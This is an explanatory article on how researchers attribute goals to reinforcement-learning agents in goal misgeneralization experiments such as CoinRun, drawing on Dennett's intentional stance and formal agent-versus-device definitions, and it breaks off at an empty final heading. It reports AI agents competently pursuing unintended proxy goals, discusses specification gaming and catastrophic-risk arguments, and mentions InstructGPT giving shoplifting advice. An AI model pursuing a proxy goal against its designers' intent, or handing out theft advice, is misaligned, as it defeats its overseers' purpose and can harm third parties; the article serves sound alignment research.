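# Attributing goals to agents from behaviour in goal misgeneralization experiments

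## The coin experiment and the question it raises

In goal misgeneralization, a machine-learning system performs competently in situations unlike those of its training but pursues goals its designers did not intend (Brown and Young, 2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*). Many of the experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and they typically use small video games and mazes. Nobody writes a goal into such an agent by hand, so experimenters infer its goal from what it does. The rules this inference should follow are disputed.

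### The experiment

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built it, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have not seen before. A program can generate as many new levels as needed. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin, the only source of points, lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles, which kill the character on contact. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

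In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; revised version published 2022), Koch, Langosco and colleagues used the game to test what goal an agent had learned. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million time steps, then put it into levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles. It sometimes bumped into the coin, but often missed it and carried on to the right-hand end of the level. Koch and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to reach the far right end, not to go after the coin.

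Describing what happened requires four terms from reinforcement learning. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that picks a move based on the pixels on the screen. The *reward function* is the designers' scoring rule, which here gives 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. *Training* is the repeated adjustment of the network. The agent plays, and a learning algorithm changes the network's internal numbers to make moves that led to more reward more likely. The network stays fixed after training, and in the test levels the agent got no further reward signal that could have corrected it. A *distribution shift* is a change between the situations an agent trained in and those it is tested in. The shift in CoinRun is small, since only the coin's position changes and the enemies, obstacles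 and controls stay the same.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, they ran a crude program that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, and it got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The agent's success rate alone therefore doesn't show that it was pursuing coins, since a character that heads right will evidently pick up many of them on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 percentage points come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The original group used a different baseline, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In one of the replication's levels, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin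 in plain view behind it.

In a more direct check, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained their own CoinRun agent and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed. If the agent had been steering towards coins when it could see them, hiding them should have lowered its reward, so it most likely collected coins by chance.

### Two goals, one record of behaviour

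The experiment works because two different goals call for the same behaviour on every ordinary level.

| Candidate goal | Training level (coin at the right-hand end) | Test level (coin at a random spot) |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Run to the right-hand end | Go to the coin, wherever it lies |
| Reach the right-hand end | Run to the right-hand end | Run to the right-hand end, even past the coin |

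Getting the coin is the *intended goal*, the one the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that required the same, or nearly the same, behaviour in training. Both are *candidate goals*, and the one an experimenter decides the agent has is the *attributed goal*. Koch and colleagues call the attributed goal the behavioural objective.

On the training levels, the two candidates are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed so far. More levels of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Choosing requires a *separating test*, a situation in which the candidates predict different behaviour. The right-hand column of the table describes one.

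Armstrong and colleagues, following the 2022 version of the work, put the idea into symbols. Let R be the reward the designers intended, R′ some other reward, π the agent's policy, and π(R) a policy that earns as much R as possible. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is some R′ for which

- in training, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R);
- in the test, π ≈ π(R′), while π(R′) and π(R) clearly differ.

In words, the agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ throughout, but this looks like maximising R only in training. The definition doesn't specify how close "≈" has to be, and it requires only that *some* R′ fit, so several might. Koch and colleagues, for example, describe the CoinRun agent's proxy sometimes as "move right" and sometimes as reaching the end of the level. The basic experiment also cannot show whether the agent's goal is the end of the level or only the wall there.

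Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formally classify levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that does best by the proxy goal also does best by the intended goal, and "distinguishing" if at least one policy that does best by the proxy goal falls short by the intended one. The definition deliberately treats the two goals unequally because it is meant to identify levels where training could penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy. Since one such policy is enough to make a level distinguishing, an agent pursuing the proxy can still achieve the intended goal there. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end, and heading right was enough to get it in more than half of the replication's test levels. Success on a single level is therefore weak evidence of which goal the agent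 has, and experimenters need either many levels or a few well-chosen ones.

### What the experiment leaves open

It is natural to say that the agent "wants" to go right, but this claim covers levels that nobody has tried as well as the recorded runs. What justifies an experimenter in making it? Koch and colleagues answer with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal is useful for predicting its behaviour. They do not assume that the network explicitly represents the right-hand end as a target.

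Whether running right was a mistake depends on whose standard is applied. Every run to the right-hand end earned the full 10 points in training, and an onlooker who saw only the training levels could fairly describe the task as a race to the end. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin when the coin and the end always coincided, but reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong and an agent earns high reward for something undesirable. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct for the situations it covers, but several goals are consistent with it. The designers' scoring rule favours the coin on the test levels too, but the agent never received a score from a level of that kind.

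### A few separating levels in training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random spot in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels, and tested all of them on levels where its position was always random. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck, and separately how often it missed the coin and reached the end. With 2% of random levels, agents missed the coin and reached the end about a third as often as before, and this rate generally fell as the share of random levels grew.

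The reward function was the same as before, so a faulty reward cannot explain the original result. A general inability to learn about coins cannot explain it either, because a slightly different set of levels produced an agent that went after them. The difference was that always running to the end now lost a little reward. If 2% of levels have a random coin, a policy that always heads for the end loses at most 0.2 of the 10 available points per level on average, and in practice less, because it hits many of those coins anyway. With no such levels it loses nothing, so reward cannot favour one goal over the other.

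In that case the outcome depends on *inductive bias*, which is whatever in a model and its training favours one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Koch and colleagues suggest that the bias favoured the end of the level because "move as far right as possible" is a very simple rule for choosing actions, simpler than finding a yellow object and steering towards it. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The 2% result shows that a little evidence can overcome the bias in CoinRun, but not what the bias consists of.

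The 2% figure is also not a general threshold. Koch and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, and some other tasks have needed a larger share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With the standard method of training on a fixed mix of levels, about 1% was enough when the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. Agents needed around 10% when the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay, and also in a more complicated game of collecting keys to open chests.

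They also proved that a small share of distinguishing levels can fail to rule out the proxy goal. Training never finds the best policy but stops within some margin of it. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin, then some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere counts as good enough. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but whether it does again depends on inductive bias.

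The kind of variety may matter as well as the amount. When Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level, even near the start, where it had never seen one. Mild variation near the end was enough to break the link between the coin and the wall.

An agent trained with no randomly placed coins and one trained with a few could look much alike on ordinary levels, since both run to the right and collect the coin. Good performance in training is therefore evidence of skill, but very little evidence about which of the two goals an agent has.

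### Where the name comes from

In 2021 Koch and colleagues called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure", a term they took from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues renamed it "goal misgeneralization" in the revised version of the work, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Shah and his DeepMind colleagues used the same name in their own paper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit both groups with introducing the term. The prefix "mis-" in the new name suggests that there was a correct way to generalize.

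### Why the attribution matters

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to fail under a distribution shift. In a capability failure, the agent loses its skill and gets stuck, acts randomly or otherwise stops doing anything useful. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues think goal misgeneralization is potentially more dangerous. An incompetent system can cause accidents, as when a self-driving car fails to brake, but a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly by its designers' standard, and it does worse as it becomes more capable. Shah and colleagues extend the argument to hypothetical systems far more powerful than a game-playing agent, and think goal misgeneralization in such systems could plausibly lead to catastrophe.

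*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, treats studies like the CoinRun experiment as the most direct empirical evidence that goals emerge spontaneously in AI systems, and reports that the CoinRun agents learned "directional preferences". Attributing preferences to the agents is a claim about their internal workings, or at least about what they would do in other settings, and it needs more support than a count of missed coins. The same runs could be described without mentioning a wrong goal, by saying that the agent learned to run right past obstacles but never learned to find coins. To claim that skills carry over while goals do not, one needs a way to identify the goal.

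Current work depends on such a method. Brown and Young want to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will show in new situations. They trained 108 maze agents on objects of various shapes and colours, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached each one first over 100 runs. They call these frequencies the agent's preferences, so their predictions are informative about goals only if the frequencies reflect the agent's goals.

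Three positions have emerged on attributing goals to agents from their behaviour. The first is that behaviour can show a goal, provided that the goal predicts what the agent does in new situations and the agent remains competent there. The second is that behaviour is never enough to identify one goal, because other goals will always fit the same behaviour. The third objects to saying that the CoinRun agent *mis*generalized, because this treats the coin as the natural lesson of its training, when it was only what the designers intended.

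## The view that a goal is what best predicts behaviour

People routinely predict one another's behaviour, without examining anyone's brain, by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and act on them. Daniel Dennett, who gave an early version of the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), calls this the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers* (1981), he argues that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. It follows that an experimenter who has found the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour has found the agent's goal, and that only a better prediction could overturn the finding.

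### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett compares three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. A predictor taking the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. A predictor taking the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what its makers designed it to do. Anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but a clock full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. A predictor taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

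One could try to predict the CoinRun agent's behaviour in three ways. Tracing every current through the computer chip would predict each move, but nobody could do it in practice. Assuming that the agent pursues the coin, as its designers intended, works on the training levels but often fails on the test levels. Assuming that it wants to reach the right-hand end works fairly well on both.

It is harder to decide which desires to attribute to such an agent than to a person. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, which for people include survival, comfort, food and the absence of pain. Jack Koch, one of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiment, points out in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) that nobody can assume such a list for an AI system, whose possible desires range much more widely. An experimenter following the rule would first attribute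 to the CoinRun agent a desire for the coin, since getting the coin was the agent's purpose. The experimenter gives up that attribution only because it predicts the agent's behaviour badly.

### Why a goal is more than a manner of speaking

Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to something only if doing so helps predict its behaviour. This answers the worry that the intentional stance fits everything, even the lectern in his lecture room. The lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same standard applies in goal misgeneralization experiments. If an experimenter makes up a goal to fit a run they have already watched, that goal has no more support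 than the lectern's desires. It gains support when it predicts runs that were not used to choose it.

Another objection is that observers attribute goals only because they cannot predict behaviour from physics. Dennett credits this objection to Robert Nozick, who imagines Martians able to predict every human movement from the motions of particles. People would be as simple to them as thermostats are to us, so the Martians would apparently have no need to attribute beliefs to people. Dennett replies that they would still miss an objective pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martians could predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords, but this prediction would not show that countless other motions, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. CoinRun has a similar pattern on a small scale. The obstacles and the moves that get past them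 differ from level to level, yet the runs mostly finish in the same place.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses information theory to define a pattern more exactly. A picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form regular bars, a shorter message can give the rule (ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white and so on) and list the exceptions. As the picture gets noisier, the list grows until the message is no shorter than 900 bits. On this definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anybody has found it. A goal can be a description of this kind. Together with the layout of the levels, "heads for the right-hand end, with these exceptions" can replace a record of every move.

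Dennett gives the example of a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Anyone who knows the state of every cell can use the rule to predict the next state with certainty. One can in principle build a computer in this grid that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the rule requires following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognises it as a chess player can predict the move with far less computation by working out White's best move. This prediction may be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

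On this view, goals are objective but not necessarily unique. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown relies on a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both may get rich, in which case there may be no ground for calling either wrong. Dennett had allowed in 1981 that two interpretations of one person might work about equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. He considered the problem negligible in practice for humans, because their many senses and varied behaviour rule out almost all the alternatives. It is much more serious for a thermostat, whose mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The CoinRun agent is closer to the thermostat, because it has only a handful of moves and one kind of level.

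### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

The view needs a way to tell when a goal predicts behaviour better than a description without one. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. They describe a system either as a *device*, by giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs, or as an *agent*, by giving the function it optimises. Any system can be described in both ways, so they compare how well each description predicts its behaviour.

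They start with three examples from Dennett. A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another. A thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so an observer gains little from choosing the goal.

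The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line and rules out most of the legal moves. The example also shows that describing a system as having goals can be useful even when the system only reacts. The CoinRun agent is such a system because its network keeps no memory of earlier screens.

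### Comparing agents with devices

The calculation needs a record of a system's inputs, x, and its outputs, y. It then has three steps.

1. **Devices.** List the possible devices and give each device d a prior weight w(d), with the weights adding up to 1. Each device assigns some probability to the recorded outputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is the *device mixture*: M_dev = Σ w(d) · P(y | x, d).
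2. **Agents.** List the candidate goals and give each goal u a prior weight w(u). For each goal, work out the best action in every situation, and assume that an agent with that goal usually takes it but sometimes errs. This gives a probability for the recorded outputs under each goal. Their weighted average is the *agent mixture*: M_agt = Σ w(u) · P(y | x, u).
3. **Comparison.** Give the two mixtures equal prior odds and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence: P(agent | x, y) = M_agt / (M_agt + M_dev).

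The second step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. An agent's error rate is unknown, so Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates from 0 to 1.

If the observer compared only the best device with the best agent instead of using averages, the device would almost always fit at least as well, because a long enough list of rules contains one that fits any record. Averaging gives each rule on a long list little weight, which penalises the device mixture for its flexibility.

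Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The list of goals had one entry for each balloon. A device chose its next move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows more than 10^14 different fixed rules. The researchers steered the triangle themselves and computed how well each mixture explained its path. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower scores mean better explanations, and a difference of one point means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

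| Behaviour of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

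The method still classifies the detour to the balloon as the work of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have led there. Neither the agent description nor the device description predicts the random path well, but the method labels it a device by a small margin.

### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on this method. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of one run. In their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if two conditions hold in the changed environment:

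- the policy earns low reward by the designers' standard;
- on average over its trajectories, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), so the agent mixture explains them better than the device mixture.

The low reward shows that something has gone wrong, and the comparison of mixtures shows that the policy is still pursuing a goal. In the same year, Shah and colleagues gave a rival definition based on the agent's capabilities.

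The second condition is stricter than the formula with R′ in the previous section, which only required some other reward to fit the behaviour. Goals must now explain the behaviour better than goal-free rules do. This condition does not identify which goal the policy has, so the observer applies Bayes' rule again within the agent mixture. The probability of a goal R after seeing τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η(R), where η(R) is the prior weight of R. The natural choice is to attribute the goal with the highest posterior probability.

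Orseau joined the project and ran a check of the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The setting imitates an agent that has trained with a goal square in a fixed place. No neural network took part. The researchers generated four types of trajectory by rule:

- *In distribution:* the goal is in its usual place, and the policy takes the shortest path to it.
- *Goal misgeneralization:* the goal has moved, but the policy takes the shortest path to the old place.
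- *Capability failure:* the policy has memorised one path from a fixed start. Placed elsewhere, it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the memorised path and can follow it.
- *Robust:* the goal has moved, and the policy takes the shortest path to its new place.

The list of goals contained every square the policy could reach, plus the goal square wherever it lay, all with equal weight. The devices reacted to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move, as in the balloon maze.

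| Type of trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies the cases as intended. The misgeneralizing and robust policies both count as agents, and can be distinguished by the misgeneralizing policy's lower reward. The policy that lost its skill also earns low reward, but its probability of being an agent is only about 0.067.

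This checks the definition's logic on very clear cases. A policy that always takes a shortest path is close to a textbook goal-pursuer, and random movement is about as far from one as possible. A trained network that hesitates, makes detours and sometimes gets stuck would fall somewhere between them. The capability failure also resembles the random path in the balloon maze, since both mixtures explain it badly and the device mixture does better by only about three points. Its label means that no goal on the list helped to predict the movement, not that some simple reaction explains it. The published figures cover whether a policy pursues a goal at all, but not how reliably the method picks out the right square.

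### A worked example

A small calculation shows how such a method would choose between the two goals in CoinRun. Suppose the agent has four actions and, at each moment, exactly one of them is best for each goal. Suppose it takes the best action for its goal 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Now suppose the coin is to its left, the end of the level is to its right, and it steps right.

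- If its goal is "go right", this was the best action, with probability 0.9.
- If its goal is "get the coin", this was one of three possible errors, with probability 0.1 / 3 ≈ 0.033.

The step is 27 times more probable under "go right". After ten such steps in a row, the ratio is 27^10, or about 2 × 10^14. An experimenter who initially thought the coin was a million times more likely to be the goal would then have to favour "go right" by about 200 million to one.

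On a training level, both goals make the same action best and give it a probability of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The odds between the goals therefore stay the same however many steps we observe.

Allowing for errors matters because otherwise a single wrong step would reduce a goal's probability to zero, and hardly any real agent would have a goal. With an error rate of 10%, each step to the left only divides the odds for "go right" by 27, so seven steps right and three left still favour that goal by about 530,000 to one. If the error rate is ε, the ratio per step is 3(1 − ε)/ε, which falls to 3 at an error rate of 50% and to 1 at 75%, where the agent is choosing at random. Behaviour can therefore reveal a goal only if the agent is reasonably good at pursuing it.

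The size of the final ratio also depends on assuming that errors at different steps are independent, but a network's errors may well have a common cause. If its goal were to get coins but it failed to recognise the coin against the background, it might run past the coin for ten steps in a row, and those steps would be little more than one piece of evidence. Runs on ten different levels are better evidence than ten steps on the same level.

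### What the comparison depends on

The calculation ranks only the goals on the list. If the experimenter adds "reach the wall at the end of the level", that goal also gives every step to the right a probability of 0.9, so it ties with "go right" and only their prior weights separate them. If the experimenter had listed the wall and the coin but not "go right", the wall would have beaten the coin by the same factor of 2 × 10^14. A huge ratio shows that one candidate predicts much better than another, which can be true even if neither is correct or predicts well.

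In one run of the balloon maze, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When goals had to stay fixed, the agent mixture scored 92.1 and the devices 64.5. Lower scores are better, so the triangle looked like a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, which lowered the agent score to 30.3 and made the same path look overwhelmingly like an agent's. The researchers also remark that the triangle that turned at walls may seem to want to avoid them. But the list of possible goals contained only balloons, so "avoid walls" was never compared with the device rule.

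CoinRun might be a difficult case because "move right, and jump when something is in the way" is a fairly short rule from inputs to outputs. A device mixture that gave this rule enough weight might explain the agent's runs as well as any goal could. Langosco and colleagues computed the two mixtures only for the grid, so it is unknown how the CoinRun agent would fare. For CoinRun, they relied on the agent's visible skill and a plausible proxy goal.

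They also acknowledge that their definition is hard to apply in practice. It is generally hard to choose a useful prior over goals, and the computation soon becomes intractable in large and complex environments. The observer must in effect solve the game once for each candidate goal to know the best action in every situation. They mention an alternative, which is to train a new agent on each candidate goal and see how often it produces the observed trajectory. This would account for the mistakes that trained networks make, but they consider it intractable in practice. They add that the division into agents and devices does not suit every system, such as one composed of several agents. Later researchers have proposed other measures of goal-directedness, which have also drawn criticism.

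The choice of prior can decide whether a system is classed as an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues consider a device mixture that contains every computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Some of those programs take a goal and work out the best actions for it. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device by adding the length of one such program, which puts a fixed limit on how strongly the agent description can be favoured. A prior that also penalises long computations weakens this effect, but it doesn't penalise agent descriptions for the computation used in planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

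Dennett would probably resist part of this. He thought it intolerable that something should be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, and insisted that the success or failure of the intentional stance is objective. Koch reconciles the two views in his essay. He argues that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that there is a fact about how well a given description predicts the system for an observer with given information. Experimenters should therefore report an attributed goal with the alternatives it outperformed and the weights those alternatives had. Without these, two experimenters could attribute different goals from the same runs without either making a mistake.

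The first condition of the definition is also incomplete. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but never define what counts as low reward. This doesn't matter in easy cases, but the agent in the CoinRun replication had a low reward compared with a perfect player, yet did slightly better than a crude program that moved rightwards at random. Marklund and colleagues prefer to compare an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. By that standard even the CoinRun agent is useful, since without a player nobody collects any coins. An experimenter has to choose one of these standards before applying the definition, and the choice does not depend on what the agent is pursuing.

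### Does a good record justify the next prediction?

In 2021 Rohin Shah, later first author on DeepMind's goal misgeneralization paper, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Koch's essay. He mostly agreed with the essay and accepted the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but he doubted whether it could support arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

According to those arguments, an AI system will do something new once it is deployed, and this could lead to human extinction. People usually explain the new behaviour by saying that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if being an agent only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, then the evidence for agency comes from situations that someone has already observed, none of which involved human extinction. It is then unclear why the same description should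 hold in such a different situation. Shah concluded that the arguments need another foundation, such as the details of a system's internal mechanism, trends in empirical results, or an analysis of inductive biases.

Koch answered that the intentional stance can do more than explain behaviour after the fact. One can require a goal to also predict what the system does outside the situations already observed. A description that meets this requirement has to reflect the real causes of the behaviour fairly closely, and finding one takes assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases. Koch regarded these as adding to the intentional stance rather than replacing it. He granted that the stance alone does not make the case for AI risk, but thought it helps to show that the case still needs an account of why descriptions in terms of goals should generalize well for systems of this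 kind.

The two agreed more than their exchange may suggest, since both thought that a record of successful predictions needs other support before anyone extends it to very different conditions. Koch's requirement rules out the lectern and any goal invented to fit old data. Experimenters can apply it directly by attributing "go right" on the basis of a hundred levels with a randomly placed coin, then checking whether that goal predicts the agent's behaviour in the next thousand.

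But those thousand levels are of the same kind as the first hundred. If the attribution predicts behaviour correctly on them, it has still been tested only on levels with displaced coins, and not on levels that run from right to left or have no right-hand end. Further experiments can cover these cases, but Shah's question then applies to the cases they leave out. Koch acknowledges in the essay that the stance can fail under some distribution shifts, just as knowing a computer's design does not help predict what it will do in liquid helium.

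## Why the agent must stay competent when conditions change

Behaviour can reveal an agent's goal only if the agent pursues it with some skill. Researchers therefore look for *competence under shift*, visible skill that the agent keeps after a distribution shift, before they attribute a failure to a different goal.

An agent that keeps bumping into walls in a new environment does badly by its designers' standard and by any other reasonable one, and loss of skill is enough to explain its failure. But if an agent crosses a level full of obstacles and ends up in the wrong place, loss of skill cannot explain how it got there.

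The reason an agent fails also affects how to fix it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts reward. Better outcome predictions should help if the agent fails because those predictions are poor, but they could make matters worse if its reward model is biased, since the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

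### What counts as a capability and what counts as a goal

Shah and colleagues build their definition of goal misgeneralization on two simpler ones:

- A model is *capable of* a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with the effort of teaching the task from scratch. Tuning may mean rewording a language model's instructions or training the model briefly on a little more data.
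- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the model already does the corresponding task well there, without tuning.

Every goal consistent with a model's behaviour is therefore also one of its capabilities, but a model may have many capabilities it doesn't show. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. On CoinRun's test levels, for example, the agent's behaviour is consistent with reaching the right-hand end but not with getting the coin.

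Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally, and they accept that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour.

Shah and colleagues also set three requirements for a good example. The model must behave well in training and badly in the test, with no further tuning in between. It must still show clear capabilities in the test. Finally, it must score close to the optimum on some non-trivial task in the test. Without the word "non-trivial", an agent stuck in a corner would meet the third requirement, because it performs the task "stay in the corner" perfectly. They don't define the word, so experimenters have to judge which tasks are too trivial to count.

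### Following the wrong partner

The clearest contrast between skilled and unskilled failure comes from an agent that DeepMind trained in earlier research on imitation. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere, loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and can observe the rewards it has received. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it. Although the agent was never rewarded for following itself, it learned to follow the partner and to remember the order if the partner disappeared partway through.

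Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and accumulated more and more negative reward. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, so competently following the wrong partner led to a far lower score than incompetence usually does.

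"Follow the partner" explains the first result well, including the agent's success in getting past obstacles. It is less clear whether the agent could have achieved the intended goal, which required noticing the penalties, leaving the partner and working out the order alone. Shah and colleagues argue that this is straightforward in principle because the agent observes its rewards. But they list only two capabilities for the agent, traversing the environment and imitating another agent, and neither is the ability to work out the order alone.

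### Shields, trees and redundant questions

The agents' ability to achieve the intended goal is easier to establish in Monster Gridworld. The 14 by 14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns one point, and a collision with a monster costs one point unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, and then collect apples.

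Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the rest on 100 episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, agents trained on the longer episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests they did so by accident. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples. They were able to collect apples, since they had done so in training.

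The agents' goal is harder to state. "Always prefer shields" predicts more shields than they collected, and "prefer shields only when monsters are present" predicts fewer. Shah and colleagues place the behaviour on a spectrum between the two and describe the goal as collecting apples and shields. This description is reasonable, but a blend with adjustable weights can fit many more records of behaviour than either goal alone, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the blend.

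Tree Gridworld tests the rule on an agent that never stops learning. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and new trees appear more slowly when few are left, so the best policy leaves some standing. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the world and then earned almost nothing for a long time, before it learned to chop sustainably. According to Shah and colleagues, the agent's goal when its reward first peaked was close to chopping as fast as possible. One could also say that it had not yet learned what happens when the trees run out, which would be a gap in its skill. It learned to hold back only after a long period of failure, which is hard to call quick tuning.

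The fourth experiment used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt described a computer that asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression, and it gave ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Shah and colleagues then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher generally asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question. For example, given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8.

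The user's reply contained no new information, so Gopher evidently could have computed the sum at once, although it got 6 plus −4 wrong in another dialogue. Shah and colleagues describe the goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. A simple habit of opening with a question, as all ten examples did, would produce the same behaviour. Their definition doesn't distinguish a goal from a habit, provided that the model performs the corresponding task well. The comparison of agents with devices described in the previous section might well favour the habit.

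A failure isn't goal misgeneralization just because the agent acts competently. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, only as a possible example. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, so it was clearly competent. But during training OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred answers of this kind. If they did, the failure came from faulty feedback, not goal misgeneralization.

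### One agent under four definitions

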